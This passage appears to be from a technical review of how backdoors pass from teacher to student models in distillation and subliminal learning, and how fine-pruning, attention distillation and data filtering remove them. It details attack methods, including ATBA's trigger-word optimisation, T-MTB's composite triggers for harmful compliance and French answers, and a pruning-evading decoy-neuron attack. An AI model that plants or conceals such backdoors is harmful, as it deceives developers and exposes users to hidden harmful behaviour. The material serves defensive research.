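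This control matters less for INK. Liu and colleagues do not report the clean model's ASR. Higher contrast might well make a clean model less accurate, but it is unlikely to make the model assign more than 90% of images to one particular class.

An attacker who can fool clean models may still prefer a backdoor. Wang and Zhao point out that it is hard to make an adversarial pattern that works on many models and survives changes in lighting and viewing angle. A backdoor trigger can be a simple patch, which is much more robust.

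### Repairing the teacher before distillation

BackWeak survives ordinary distillation, but not if the teacher is repaired first. Wang and Zhao repaired CIFAR-10 teachers with Neural Attention Distillation, which trains a suspect model to match the internal attention patterns of a copy fine-tuned on clean images. They then distilled the repaired teachers into MobileNet-V2 students. Each cell gives the figure without the repair, then with it.

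| Teacher | Teacher ASR | Student ASR | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 100% to 5.8% | 97.5% to 3.3% | 88.0% to 70.7% | 89.8% to 85.7% |
| VGG-16 | 99.9% to 5.8% | 99.3% to 3.2% | 86.1% to 77.1% | 88.9% to 86.3% |
| RegNet-Y | 99.9% to 11.1% | 96.6% to 9.8% | 87.3% to 63.0% | 89.3% to 83.9% |

The final student ASRs are slightly below those of students with clean teachers (3.7%, 3.4% and 11.9%), so the repair appears to have stopped the transfer completely. The repair lowered the teachers' accuracy by 9 to 24 points but the students' by only 3 to 5, probably because the students also learned from correct labels. Wang and Zhao think the repair works because BackWeak depends on small shifts in the teacher's probabilities, which substantial retraining erases.

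SCAR's students, by contrast, still had ASRs of 89.2% to 99.9% after the same repair method, and 97.4% to 99.5% after fine-pruning, another repair method. This would be expected if SCAR's trigger fools clean models, since repairing the teacher's backdoor would not make the student resistant. The repair may also have been too mild, because attention distillation lowered the SCAR teacher's accuracy by only 4 points. Showing that SCAR is the more durable backdoor would require testing both attacks against equally strong repairs.

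### Attacks through internal activations

In feature distillation, the student imitates the teacher's internal activations, which gives an attacker another way to pass a backdoor to the student. *Like Teacher, Like Pupil* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack that stores the backdoor in the activations of particular layers. According to Wang and Zhao, this attack, like ADBA, assumes that the attacker fully controls the teacher's training.

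Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe what is probably the same attack, which they call CKD, in *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model*. The trigger drives some of the teacher's neurons towards a fixed value, and feature distillation passes this response to the student. To demonstrate the general threat, they also backdoored an image classifier with an older attack designed for transfer learning, where developers adapt an existing model to a new task. They uploaded the classifier to Hugging Face, a public model repository, downloaded it from another account and distilled it into a student, which still had the backdoor.

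Chen and colleagues measured internal activations on 100 randomly chosen images and found that they varied more in models with any of three backdoors than in clean models. Their defence, RobustKD, therefore penalises high variance in the features during distillation and uses a separate loss on the correct labels to help preserve accuracy. Across two attacks, four datasets and six network types, it reduced the ASR by an average of 85%. They report that it also worked against attacks adapted to it. However, three backdoors are limited evidence for a general rule, and RobustKD would have little to correct if a backdoor left the variance of the activations unchanged.

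## Attacks on language models built to survive distillation

Earlier language-model backdoors mostly disappeared in distillation because their triggers almost never occurred in the transfer corpus. An attacker who can guess the corpus can take the trigger words from it. The ATBA attack does this to text classifiers, such as models that label reviews as positive or negative, and the T-MTB attack does it to chat models.

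### Optimising trigger words with a shadow student

*Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces the adaptive transferable backdoor attack (ATBA). The attacker publishes a backdoored classifier, which a developer then distils on clean text. If the target class is "positive", the candidate triggers are words that occur in positive training texts but in no negative ones. The attacker compares a clean teacher's internal representation of each word with its representations of positive and negative texts. The attack discards words that resemble negative texts, because they would work badly, and words like "good", because they would look suspicious.

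To choose among the remaining words, the attacker trains a shadow student on the teacher's outputs for clean text, much as in ADBA. The shadow student's gradients show which words would push its prediction towards the target class. The attacker updates the trigger, trains the teacher on it and repeats the process. Every change replaces a whole word, since words can't be adjusted slightly as pixels can in an image attack. The attacker lengthens the trigger if the shadow student responds too weakly, and shortens it to make it less noticeable if the response is stronger than necessary.

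Cheng and colleagues backdoored BERT-Large, GPT2-XL and OPT-6.7B on five classification tasks, two on sentiment and one each on offensive language, Covid misinformation and news topics. They then distilled each backdoored model into three smaller ones. The teachers' attack success rates were all at least 98%. The 45 students' rates averaged 83% and ranged from 60% to almost 100%. By contrast, on one of the sentiment tasks, which uses customer reviews, the success rate of ordinary triggers fell from 100% in the teacher to below 20% in the students.

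The attack seems to work best when the shadow student resembles the real one. For the BERT teacher, the shadow student was a BERT-Base model, and of the three real students, the BERT-Base one had the highest ASR on four of the five tasks. Cheng and colleagues also assume that the developer distils on the same dataset that the attacker used. This assumption is more plausible because their attacker publishes the clean dataset together with the teacher.

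### Does the ATBA backdoor come from the teacher?

Cheng and colleagues mention that their trigger still works when the teacher is clean. Wang and Zhao found the same problem with ADBA on CIFAR-10. It happens here because a word that occurs only in positive reviews is evidence that a review is positive, and any student trained on those reviews can learn this without a backdoored teacher.

One of Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggests how large this effect may be. They varied the weight of the teacher's soft labels in the student's loss on customer reviews, and the student's ASR ranged from about 50% to 90%. No setting gave a lower ASR than training without the teacher, so ordinary training on clean reviews apparently gave an ASR of around 50%. The ordinary triggers scored below 20%, so the test probably excluded positive reviews, which could otherwise explain a figure of 50% in a two-class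 task.

The teacher may therefore account for up to 40 points of the ASR. Even this could be an overestimate, because soft labels from a clean teacher might also strengthen the student's response to positive words.

Cheng and colleagues also had a language model turn the trigger words for customer reviews into a fluent sentence. The attack success rate exceeded 80% in eight of nine student models, and they attribute the improvement to the sentence's meaning. But adding a pleasant sentence to a negative review does make the review more positive, so it is debatable whether this is still a backdoor. They tested only classification and left text generation to future work.

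### Words that are common alone and rare together

T-MTB, the transferable multi-token backdoor, targets text generation. In De Muri and colleagues' study, the attacker trains and publishes the teacher but has no access to the student or the transfer corpus. The developer distils the teacher's logits on a clean public corpus, and the attacker has to guess which corpus, or at least what kind of text it contains.

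Because rare triggers don't transfer and common ones expose the backdoor, T-MTB uses a trigger made of several words, usually three. Each word is common in the expected corpus, but they rarely occur in the same prompt. The teacher shows the target behaviour reliably only when all of them are present. But its training data contained these words only in poisoned examples, which didn't teach it that one of them alone is harmless. A single word therefore shifts the teacher's probabilities slightly towards the target.

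Suppose, with invented numbers, that the target behaviour is answering in French. Let p be the teacher's probability of beginning its answer in French and k the number of trigger words in the prompt. Suppose also that each word adds 5 to the log-odds:

log [p/(1 − p)] = −12 + 5k

| Trigger words in the prompt | Log-odds of French | Probability of French |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −12 | 0.0006% |
| 1 | −7 | 0.09% |
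| 2 | −2 | 12% |
| 3 | 3 | 95% |

Out of 1,000 responses to prompts with one trigger word, about one would be in French, so a developer who read a sample would probably notice nothing. But in logit distillation, the student sees on every such prompt that French is about 150 times as likely as usual. If the student also learns to add 5 to the logit for French for each trigger word, it will answer in French 95% of the time when all three trigger words are present, even if it has never seen them together.

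The student has to learn this shift quite accurately. If it adds only 4 for each word, its probability of French on a prompt with one word is 0.03% instead of 0.09%, which barely affects the loss. But on the full trigger, its probability of French is 50% instead of 95%. If it adds only 3 for each word, that probability is less than 5%. This could help explain why ASRs differ so much between students. It also suggests why the words need to be common, since each prompt gives only a very weak training signal.

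The example assumes that the effects of the words add up. If a teacher responded only to the complete trigger, single words would carry no information about the backdoor. Measuring how the teacher's probabilities change with one, two and three trigger words would test the assumption. Mansurov and colleagues later found that a trigger of this kind passed through logits but not through sampled text, which is at least consistent with small shifts in probability.

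### Two behaviours and four corpora

De Muri and colleagues tested T-MTB with two target behaviours, complying with harmful requests and answering in French. The main experiments distilled Llama-3.1-8B teachers into Llama-3.2-3B students on four public corpora:

- Alpaca, the corpus from their test of earlier attacks
- 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, where people share their chats with ChatGPT
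- CodeAlpaca, with 20,000 programming tasks
- 25,000 problems from OpenMathInstruct-2, a mathematics dataset

They chose a separate trigger for each of four corpora and distilled each resulting teacher on all four, so most students trained on a corpus that the attacker had not anticipated. The teachers looked fairly normal, scoring 0.65 or 0.66 on the MMLU knowledge test, compared with 0.68 for the original model. But those with the harmful backdoor scored about 0.46 instead of 0.55 on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions.

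The table shows results for the trigger chosen for Alpaca, averaged over three runs. The second column shows the number of instructions that contain each trigger word, summed over the trigger words and divided by the size of the corpus.

| Corpus | Trigger words per 100 instructions | Instructions with the full trigger | French, ASR | French, FTR | Harmful, ASR | Harmful, FTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
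| Alpaca | 27 | 128 | 62.8% | 1.9% | 23.9% | 1.9% |
| CodeAlpaca | 33 | 3 | 50.2% | 1.9% | 8.9% | 2.3% |
| ShareGPT | 11 | 39 | 13.4% | 3.5% | 7.8% | 2.2% |
| Mathematics | 9 | 0 | 10.6% | 0.2% | 24.0% | 15.8% |

The French backdoor gives the clearest evidence that individual trigger words can pass a backdoor to the student. On CodeAlpaca, the student answered in French on half of the triggered prompts, although the full trigger occurred in only three of its 20,000 training instructions. ShareGPT contained the full trigger 39 times, but its student's ASR was far lower. The ASRs follow the frequency of the individual words more closely than that of the full trigger. Triggers chosen for the mathematics corpus did not transfer well to the other corpora.

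The evidence that harmful compliance transferred was weaker. Without any trigger, students of a clean teacher complied with 9% to 10% of harmful requests after distillation on Alpaca, ShareGPT or CodeAlpaca, and with 20% after distillation on mathematics. On ShareGPT and CodeAlpaca, the backdoored teacher's students complied about as often with the trigger as the clean teacher's students did without it. The trigger raised compliance by about six points, so part of the backdoor survived, but the attacker gained little beyond what distilling a clean teacher would have provided.

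The FTRs are low because the teacher's training included refusals of harmful requests that lacked the trigger, and the students learned these too. The backdoor therefore comes with better results on untriggered requests, as in Luo and colleagues' on-policy experiments.

De Muri and colleagues considered French a demanding test because a student distilled on English text has to produce tokens that rarely occur in that text. Yet French transferred better than compliance with harmful instructions on every corpus except mathematics. One possible reason is that any instruction can be answered in French, so the teacher's tendency to use French can affect its probabilities on every prompt. Its tendency to comply with harmful instructions has much less opportunity to affect them when the instruction is harmless.

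### Changing how often the words occur

Direct exposure to the trigger might instead explain the Alpaca results, since 128 of the Alpaca instructions contained the full trigger. Fu and colleagues transferred backdoors with only about 50 triggered prompts, though they used on-policy distillation.

De Muri and colleagues ran two experiments that make this unlikely. In the first, they distilled students on the part of Alpaca that contains none of the trigger words, then gradually added back the instructions with at least one. Transfer became steadily stronger for both target behaviours. In the second, they added the instructions with all three trigger words first, then those with two and finally those with one. Most of the transfer came from the instructions with exactly one trigger word, probably because there are so many of them.

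Trigger words that were more common in the corpus generally transferred better, especially for French, but no single method of choosing them was best for all four corpora.

It is harder to explain why the student's ASR was low when the trigger for harmful compliance was a single word, since the complete trigger presumably occurred in thousands of Alpaca instructions. The student may learn too little about harmful compliance from harmless instructions, but this should limit the ASR of a three-word trigger as well.

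Composite triggers also make it harder to protect a student by cleaning the corpus. A developer who removed every Alpaca instruction containing the full trigger would delete 128 instructions and keep thousands that contain one of its words. Sumit and colleagues therefore warn that their result for clean corpora, where the backdoor disappeared, applies to simple rare triggers and not to composite ones. Removing every instruction that contains any of the words should work better, but the developer would need to know the words, which are too ordinary to stand out. In a revised version of their paper for a 2026 workshop, De Muri and colleagues also study possible defences and cases in which the backdoor fails to transfer.

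### The 60% attack success rate

De Muri and colleagues report that T-MTB reaches an ASR of about 60% in students. This figure (59.9%) is for the harmful backdoor in a student distilled on ShareGPT, after the attacker had chosen words for Alpaca, ShareGPT and CodeAlpaca together. The FTR was 6.4%, which is 53.5 points lower. Fu and colleagues call this difference the conditional gap, and its size means that a general loss of safety training explains little of this result.

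However, the test prompts contained every word chosen for any of the three corpora, so a request could include up to nine stray words instead of three. The extra words might make a harmful request harder to recognise, even for a student without a backdoor. Testing a clean teacher's student on the same prompts would show how much this contributes. The backdoored teacher's students were also less vulnerable on the other two corpora, with ASRs of 16.9% on Alpaca and 36.9% on CodeAlpaca.

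De Muri and colleagues repeated the Alpaca experiment with other models, using three-word triggers. There the FTR changes the picture considerably.

| Teacher and student | Harmful, ASR | Harmful, FTR | Gap | French, ASR | French, FTR | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | 63.3% | 45.3% | 18.0 points | 49.7% | 1.7% | 48.0 points |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | 25.3% | 5.1% | 20.2 points | 62.8% | 1.9% | 60.9 points |
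| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | 20.7% | 21.1% | −0.4 points | 68.6% | 3.3% | 65.3 points |

Qwen's student had the highest ASR for harmful compliance, but it complied with 45.3% of harmful requests without the trigger. Mistral's student complied equally often with and without the trigger, so its 20.7% ASR is not evidence of a backdoor. The teachers complied with less than 5% of harmful requests without the trigger, so the students did not simply copy this behaviour from them. Distillation seems to have weakened the students' own safety training, as it did in the students of clean teachers.

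The French backdoor doesn't have this problem, because students of clean teachers never answered in French. It transferred well in all three pairs and had its largest gap in Mistral, which comes from a different developer than Llama 2. A backdoor can therefore transfer between models with different starting weights if its trigger words are common enough. The Llama 2 student's French figures are identical to the Llama 3 student's on Alpaca, which may be a coincidence or a copying error, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them.

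### The student's learning rate

De Muri and colleagues describe T-MTB as robust to the developer's training choices. The backdoor transferred under most settings, but its strength depended heavily on the learning rate. The table gives results for Llama 3 students distilled on Alpaca, and its MMLU scores are for the students of the harmful teacher.

| Learning rate | Harmful, ASR | Harmful, FTR | French, ASR | French, FTR | MMLU |
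|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter of the default | 39.9% | 31.6% | 28.1% | 4.0% | 0.61 |
| Default | 23.9% | 2.0% | 64.0% | 1.9% | 0.60 |
| 2.5 times the default | 59.6% | 5.1% | 76.2% | 2.5% | 0.51 |
| 5 times the default | 78.9% | 18.0% | 76.9% | 2.8% | 0.38 |

At the lowest rate, the student complied with many harmful requests, but mostly without needing the trigger. The two highest rates greatly strengthened the harmful backdoor but also damaged the students' general knowledge, so a developer who checked MMLU would probably have rejected those students.

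That check would not have helped with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. At the highest LoRA learning rate tested, the ASR was 48.2% for harmful compliance and 80.5% for French, with FTRs of 3.7% and 2.7%. The students' MMLU scores were 0.58 and 0.59, almost the same as at the default settings. The 48.2% ASR is arguably better evidence of a transferable harmful backdoor than the 59.9%, because it required only three trigger words.

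## Transfer through data unrelated to the trigger or the behaviour

T-MTB works only if the trigger words occur in the transfer corpus, though they need not occur together. But a backdoor can transfer to a student through data that contain no part of the trigger and no example of the target behaviour. This is a case of subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait from teacher-generated data that have no visible connection to it. Most research on subliminal learning concerns unconditional traits, such as a favourite animal.

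### The number-sequence experiment

Cloud, Le and colleagues introduced the term in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). The standard procedure, as Nief, Fu and colleagues describe it in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), is as follows:

1. A system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) tells the teacher that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues short sequences of three-digit numbers.
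3. A filter discards any answer that contains something other than numbers and separators.
4. A copy of the original model, without the instruction about cats, trains on the remaining answers.

When asked for its favourite animal, the student then outputs "cat" more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found this in several GPT-4 models and in Qwen2.5-7B, although in Qwen the effect appeared for only four animals. The preference also transferred from teachers that had acquired it through fine-tuning.

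### Why imitation moves the student towards the teacher

Suppose a model's output on a number prompt is

n = a + kb

where b is the weight that produces a backdoor, a is a weight that affects only numbers, and k is an accidental side effect of b on the numbers. Teacher and student both start with a = b = 0. Training the teacher on the backdoor raises its b to 1, which changes its output on the number prompt from 0 to k. The student then minimises half the squared difference between the two outputs:

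½(a + kb − k)²

At the start, the derivative with respect to b is −k². A gradient step with learning rate η therefore raises the student's b by ηk², whether k is positive or negative. The student moves towards the backdoor because b has the same side effect in both models. If the student were a different model, with side effect k′, the step would be ηkk′, which could just as easily lower b.

The same argument works for any number of weights. Let d be the change in weights that turned the starting model into the teacher, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights on some input. For small changes, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jd, and the student's step s is ηJᵀJd. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

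d · s = η‖Jd‖²

which is never negative. On any input, the student moves towards the teacher or at right angles to it, but not away.

Cloud and colleagues' theorem adds a statement about behaviour. If the teacher took one gradient step on its own training loss, d points in the direction that reduces this loss fastest, so the student's step can't increase the loss either. The theorem has several conditions:

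- Teacher and student have the same starting weights.
- The teacher has taken a single, sufficiently small gradient step.
- The student's step is small too.
- The student imitates the teacher's actual outputs. Sampled text gives the right step only on average.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a backdoor transfers. A backdoored teacher's loss includes both clean and triggered examples, and the student could reduce the total by improving only on the clean ones. The overlap can also be zero, as in the earlier traffic-sign example, where the sticker weight had no effect on clean signs (k = 0), so the student's sticker weight never changed.

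### Many steps instead of one

Real training takes thousands of steps, and after the first one the student no longer has the weights for which the theorem holds. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to a teacher that takes many steps. Part of the student's update still has the form that helps transfer, but the teacher's steps on other examples add terms that could help or hinder it.

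Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, measured the effect in a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits. The student started from the same weights and was trained to match only the teacher's three extra outputs, on images of random noise. It then classified an average of 55.3% of real digits correctly over 100 runs.

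The gradient for imitating the teacher was aligned with the gradient for classifying digits on 78% of steps, but very weakly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075 (1 would mean the same direction). When Kitkana and Arora removed the shared component on those steps, accuracy fell to 10.1%, about chance, although the student imitated the extra outputs as well as before. Even very weak alignment can evidently add up if it is mostly in the same direction.

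Ordinary outputs may reveal much less about a hidden behaviour. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing, then trained students to imitate only its outputs on handwritten digits. They mainly studied quantum models but also tested conventional networks. Among the conventional students, a very small fully connected network showed about 41% of the teacher's confusion rate, wider ones showed less, and convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, showed almost none.

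### A French backdoor in number sequences

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether a language-model backdoor can transfer this way. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 226 prompts with a female name, answered in French, and on 226 prompts with a male name and 2,057 with no name, all answered in English. The resulting teachers answered in French on 95.5% of prompts with a female name, on 95.1% when the female name did not appear in the fine-tuning data, and never on other prompts.

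Each teacher then continued 200,000 number sequences. The team discarded answers that the original model would also have given, and scored the rest by how much more likely they were under the teacher than under the original model. They kept the highest-scoring half, about 90,000.

The student started as the original Qwen3.5-9B and trained on the teacher's probabilities at each position of these answers. Dubiński and colleagues restricted the probabilities to the 29 tokens that occur in valid number sequences, so the training data contained no information about how likely the teacher was to use a French word.

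The experiment had three runs, each with a new teacher, new number sequences and a new student. The table shows how often each student answered in French when the prompt contained a female name.

| Measure | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French answers, names from the teacher's training | 15.0% | 16.8% | 38.8% | 23.5% |
| French answers, new names | 11.8% | 12.2% | 36.8% | 20.2% |
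| French answers, new prompt template | 10.2% | 13.5% | 28.2% | 17.3% |
| Student's gap | 10.0 | 10.5 | 15.6 | 12.0 |
| Teacher's gap | 35.3 | 41.5 | 49.5 | 42.1 |

No student answered in French when the prompt had a male name or no name, so the students had learned the condition as well as the behaviour, and the condition applied to female names in general. This is stronger evidence of a transferred backdoor than most of the earlier results, because the false trigger rate was zero and the corpus contained no names.

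The gap in the last two rows measures, in log-probability, how much more a female name favours French over English than a male name does. A student can have a considerable gap without answering in French, because the test always took the model's most likely next token, so French appears only when it is more likely than English. In some further runs, Dubiński and colleagues found a gap but no French answers, so a test that only counted French answers would have missed the backdoor in those students.

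Two choices made transfer easier than it would normally be. The first was selecting the answers most typical of the teacher, which a developer would have no reason to do, although an attacker who supplies the data could. All three runs used this selection, so its contribution is unknown. The second was using LoRA only in the attention layers, which combine information from different positions. Dubiński and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't standard practice. When teacher and student had LoRA of the same size in all layers, the rate of French answers never exceeded 1%.

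### Why sampled text needs so much more data

The backdoor also passed through sampled text, but only with 4.5 million number sequences. The student gave its first French answers after about 3.4 million training examples. Its final rate of French answers was almost the same for familiar female names (8.5%), new female names (8.2%) and a new template (7.8%), and it remained zero without a female name.

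The earlier example with two weights suggests why text is so much less efficient. Suppose the student trains on two number prompts, one with k = 0.1 and the other with k = −0.1. The teacher's outputs are 0.1 and −0.1, and the student can match both only with a = 0 and b = 1, the complete backdoor. If sampling makes the teacher's outputs look like 0.2 and −0.2, the best match has b = 2. If it makes them look like 0 and 0, the best match has b = 0, and the backdoor is gone. Because b has only a small effect on these outputs, an error of 0.1 in them becomes an error of 1 in b.

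*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The teacher's trait was a known steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activations, so the researchers could directly measure how well the student recovered it. When the student had the teacher's full probabilities, a few hundred number sequences were enough for almost perfect recovery. When it had only sampled text, recovery was well below that level even with tens of thousands of sequences. A few hundred sequences therefore contain enough information about the trait, and the additional text is needed mainly to average out sampling errors.

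This also explains why training repeatedly on the same text works less well than training on more text, since the errors stay the same. Sampling new answers to old prompts worked as well as adding new prompts. But Chen and colleagues tested only animal preferences, and their student could learn only a single vector.

### Divergence tokens and steering vectors

Researchers have proposed several explanations of how number sequences carry a trait, including two that bear directly on backdoors. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect to divergence tokens. If teachers with different favourite animals always choose their most likely next token, their number sequences differ at only a few positions. The student learns the preference mainly from the divergence tokens at these positions, and leaving them out of the training loss largely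 prevents the transfer.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that the instruction to love cats acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector. When they removed this vector from the teacher while it generated numbers, the preference barely transferred. When they undid the corresponding change in a trained student, more than half of the effect disappeared. Their explanation also helps predict which traits transfer. For four of 16 animals, adding that animal's vector to the original Qwen model didn't produce the preference, and these four preferences didn't transfer either.

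According to Mansurov and colleagues, both explanations predict that backdoors won't transfer through unrelated text, because a backdoored teacher's outputs are unaffected when the trigger is absent. That assumption can fail. Training a model to respond to female names can also slightly change how it continues number sequences, and the French result shows that this sometimes happens. When it does, the student can learn from the resulting divergence tokens. Repeating the French experiment without those tokens would test whether they transfer the backdoor.

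A steering vector can produce a conditional behaviour even though it is the same for every prompt, because its effect depends on what else is in the prompt. Suppose a later part of the network switches to French when its input exceeds 6, a female name contributes 3 and the vector contributes 4. The network then switches only when both are present. In Dubiński and colleagues' sampled-text experiment, the teacher was the original model with a steering vector, and its student still answered in French only after female names.

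A single vector may not explain everything a student can learn. Dubiński and colleagues also transferred the ability to count letters in a list of words, using ordinary answers from which they had removed anything related to counting or spelling. The student's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, while the best steering vector they could train directly on the task reached 48.8%. On counts higher than any in the teacher's training, the student was right 11.1% of the time, while steering with the vector produced no correct answers.

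Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, disagree more directly with Blank and colleagues. They found that students of steered teachers learned a vector similar to the teacher's, but students of teachers with a system prompt did not. Blank and colleagues derived the vector from the system prompt and looked at the activations just before the answer, whereas Hadley and Gultepe derived it from requests to describe each animal and averaged over the whole answer. The two teams may therefore disagree partly because they looked for different vectors.

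Fine-tuning on number sequences can make a teacher's unconditional trait conditional in the student, so that the system prompt used in training acts as an unplanned trigger. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, with a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals when given the same system prompt, 13.0% with no system prompt, and 0.9% with Qwen's default one.

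### Why the refusal backdoors did not transfer

Mansurov and colleagues' refusal backdoors barely transferred through number sequences when the student trained on sampled text, and transferred only weakly when it trained on logits. But they used 3,000 sequences, while Dubiński and colleagues used thirty times as many with probabilities and more than a thousand times as many with sampled text. The French student in the sampled-text experiment had not yet shown the backdoor at 3,000 examples either. The refusal result is therefore little evidence about whether a backdoor can transfer through a much larger amount of sampled text.

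The experiments differ in other ways too. Mansurov and colleagues used smaller models, didn't select the answers most typical of the teacher, and trained all of the student's weights. Blank and colleagues found no subliminal learning in any of three models when they trained all the weights. Nief and colleagues report that the effect is strongest at an intermediate LoRA size and disappears when all weights are trained. Since the best learning rate can vary with the number of trainable weights, the learning rates used may explain some of these results.

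Training all of a student's weights doesn't always prevent transfer, because Mansurov and colleagues transferred benchmark knowledge that way with equally few sequences. A Qwen3-0.6B student scored 56.3% on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, after training on number sequences from a teacher trained on that benchmark, compared with 47.4% when the teacher had not been trained on it. Knowledge of a benchmark probably affects more of a teacher's outputs than a backdoor triggered by one rare string does.

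### Filtering the data

Removing suspicious words from the data doesn't prevent transfer, since the data in all these experiments had already been filtered this way. Leaving out divergence tokens works better, but finding them requires comparison teachers with other traits, which are hard to build for a developer who doesn't know what the attacker planted.

In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested methods that use gradients to estimate how much each token or answer contributes to a trait. They transferred animal preferences in three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The best method, EK-FAC, worked well in some cases. In a Qwen student, the tokens it ranked in the top 10% transferred a preference for dogs as strongly as the full dataset did, but it worked less well for elephants. Scoring whole answers was unreliable. Leaving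 out divergence tokens was usually more effective.

These methods also need examples of the unwanted behaviour, such as answers that name dogs, and a model that already shows it. To use them against a backdoor, a developer would presumably need to know both the trigger and the target behaviour. The same is true of Kitkana and Arora's method of removing the shared component of the gradient. They also tried a defence that needs no such knowledge, which keeps the student close to the original model early in training. The student still classified 49.0% of digits correctly, compared with 55.3% without the defence.

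Hadley and Gultepe cite evidence that shuffling the numbers in each answer or paraphrasing the text prevents transfer. However, shuffling would ruin most useful training data, and Weckbecker and colleagues cite a case in which a trait still transferred through paraphrased messages.

Testing the student for the teacher's exact trait is not a reliable substitute for filtering. Zhao and Zhong (2026) found in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* that a teacher that prefers emerald can increase a student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. In 75% of their tests, another trait increased more than the teacher's. If backdoors behave similarly, the student's trigger or behaviour might differ slightly from the teacher's.

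### Students with a different base model

The most practical protection may be to distil into a student with a different base model. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron student on answers from their letter-counting Qwen teacher. It scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% after training on an ordinary Qwen model's answers. Direct training raised Nemotron's score to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the task. They didn't repeat this test with the French backdoor.

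Blank and colleagues suggest this happens because a steering vector's side effects on numbers differ between models, like k and k′ in the earlier example. In their tests, a trait's vector helped a model predict number sequences it had generated with that trait, but OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's sequences. Hadley and Gultepe add that these side effects seem to come from accidental features of the weights. When they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student, transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama.

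Teacher and student may not need to share all their starting weights. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) transferred digit classification between networks without closely matched starting weights, and concluded that transfer depends on whether the networks' output layers are compatible. Models from the same developer may also have enough in common for transfer. Mansurov and colleagues used number sequences to pass benchmark knowledge to Qwen and Gemma students smaller than their teachers.

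Giving the student a different base model from the teacher protects only against transfer through unrelated data. De Muri and colleagues' French backdoor passed from Llama 2 to Mistral because its trigger words were in the transfer corpus, so the student could learn their effect directly from the teacher's probabilities.

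## Removing backdoors with fine-pruning and attention distillation

A developer who wants to keep a suspect model has to remove the backdoor from its existing weights. Training on clean data may not be enough, because clean inputs may produce no gradient for the backdoor's weights, as in the toy traffic-sign example. Two early repair methods are meant to overcome this problem. Fine-pruning deletes the parts of a network that clean inputs barely activate, then trains the rest. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) trains the network to imitate a partly cleaned copy of itself.

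### Pruning the quiet neurons

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, consider a user who pays an untrusted company to train a network and gets back a backdoored one. The user has some clean validation data that the company has never had. They tested three backdoors that other researchers had designed:

- A face recogniser identifies anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as one chosen person.
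- A speech recogniser labels each spoken digit as the next one up if the recording contains a certain noise.
- A traffic-sign detector misreads any sign with a Post-it note on it. This attack has no particular target, so every wrong answer counts as a success.

Some neurons in these networks respond to triggered inputs but hardly at all to clean ones. A user can look for them without knowing the trigger:

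1. Run the network on the clean data and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. (A "neuron" here is a whole channel.)
2. Delete neurons in order, starting with the quietest.
3. Stop when accuracy on the clean data falls below a chosen threshold.

Deleting neurons changes nothing at first, because the least active ones respond to neither clean nor backdoored inputs. The backdoor then stops working while accuracy holds, and accuracy falls later. The user can't see when the backdoor stops working, so they have to keep deleting neurons until accuracy starts to drop. When Liu and colleagues allowed a 4% loss of accuracy, the ASR fell from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

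### An attack that anticipates pruning

Pruning works only if the backdoor has neurons of its own. An attacker who controls the training can prevent this in four steps:

1. Train the network on clean data.
2. Delete the quiet neurons.
3. Train the smaller network on poisoned data, restoring a neuron whenever the network is too small to learn both the task and the backdoor.
4. Put the other deleted neurons back, with their biases lowered so that they stay quiet on clean inputs.

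The restored neurons are decoys that a defender deletes first when pruning the network, while the backdoor sits among the neurons that ordinary recognition needs. In the face recogniser, the attack success rate (ASR) didn't fall until accuracy was below 23%. In the speech recogniser, getting the ASR back down to 13% reduced accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% before.

Liu and colleagues therefore added fine-tuning on clean data after the pruning. Clean inputs activate the neurons that now contain the backdoor, so training can change them. Fine-tuning alone has the opposite weakness. Suppose a neuron's output is

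h = max(0, 5s − 1)

where s is 1 if the sticker is present and 0 if it isn't. With the sticker, the output is 4. On a clean image, 5s − 1 is −1, so the output is 0 and stays at 0 if the weights change slightly. The gradient is therefore zero, and fine-tuning leaves the neuron as it was. But this is exactly the kind of neuron that pruning deletes.

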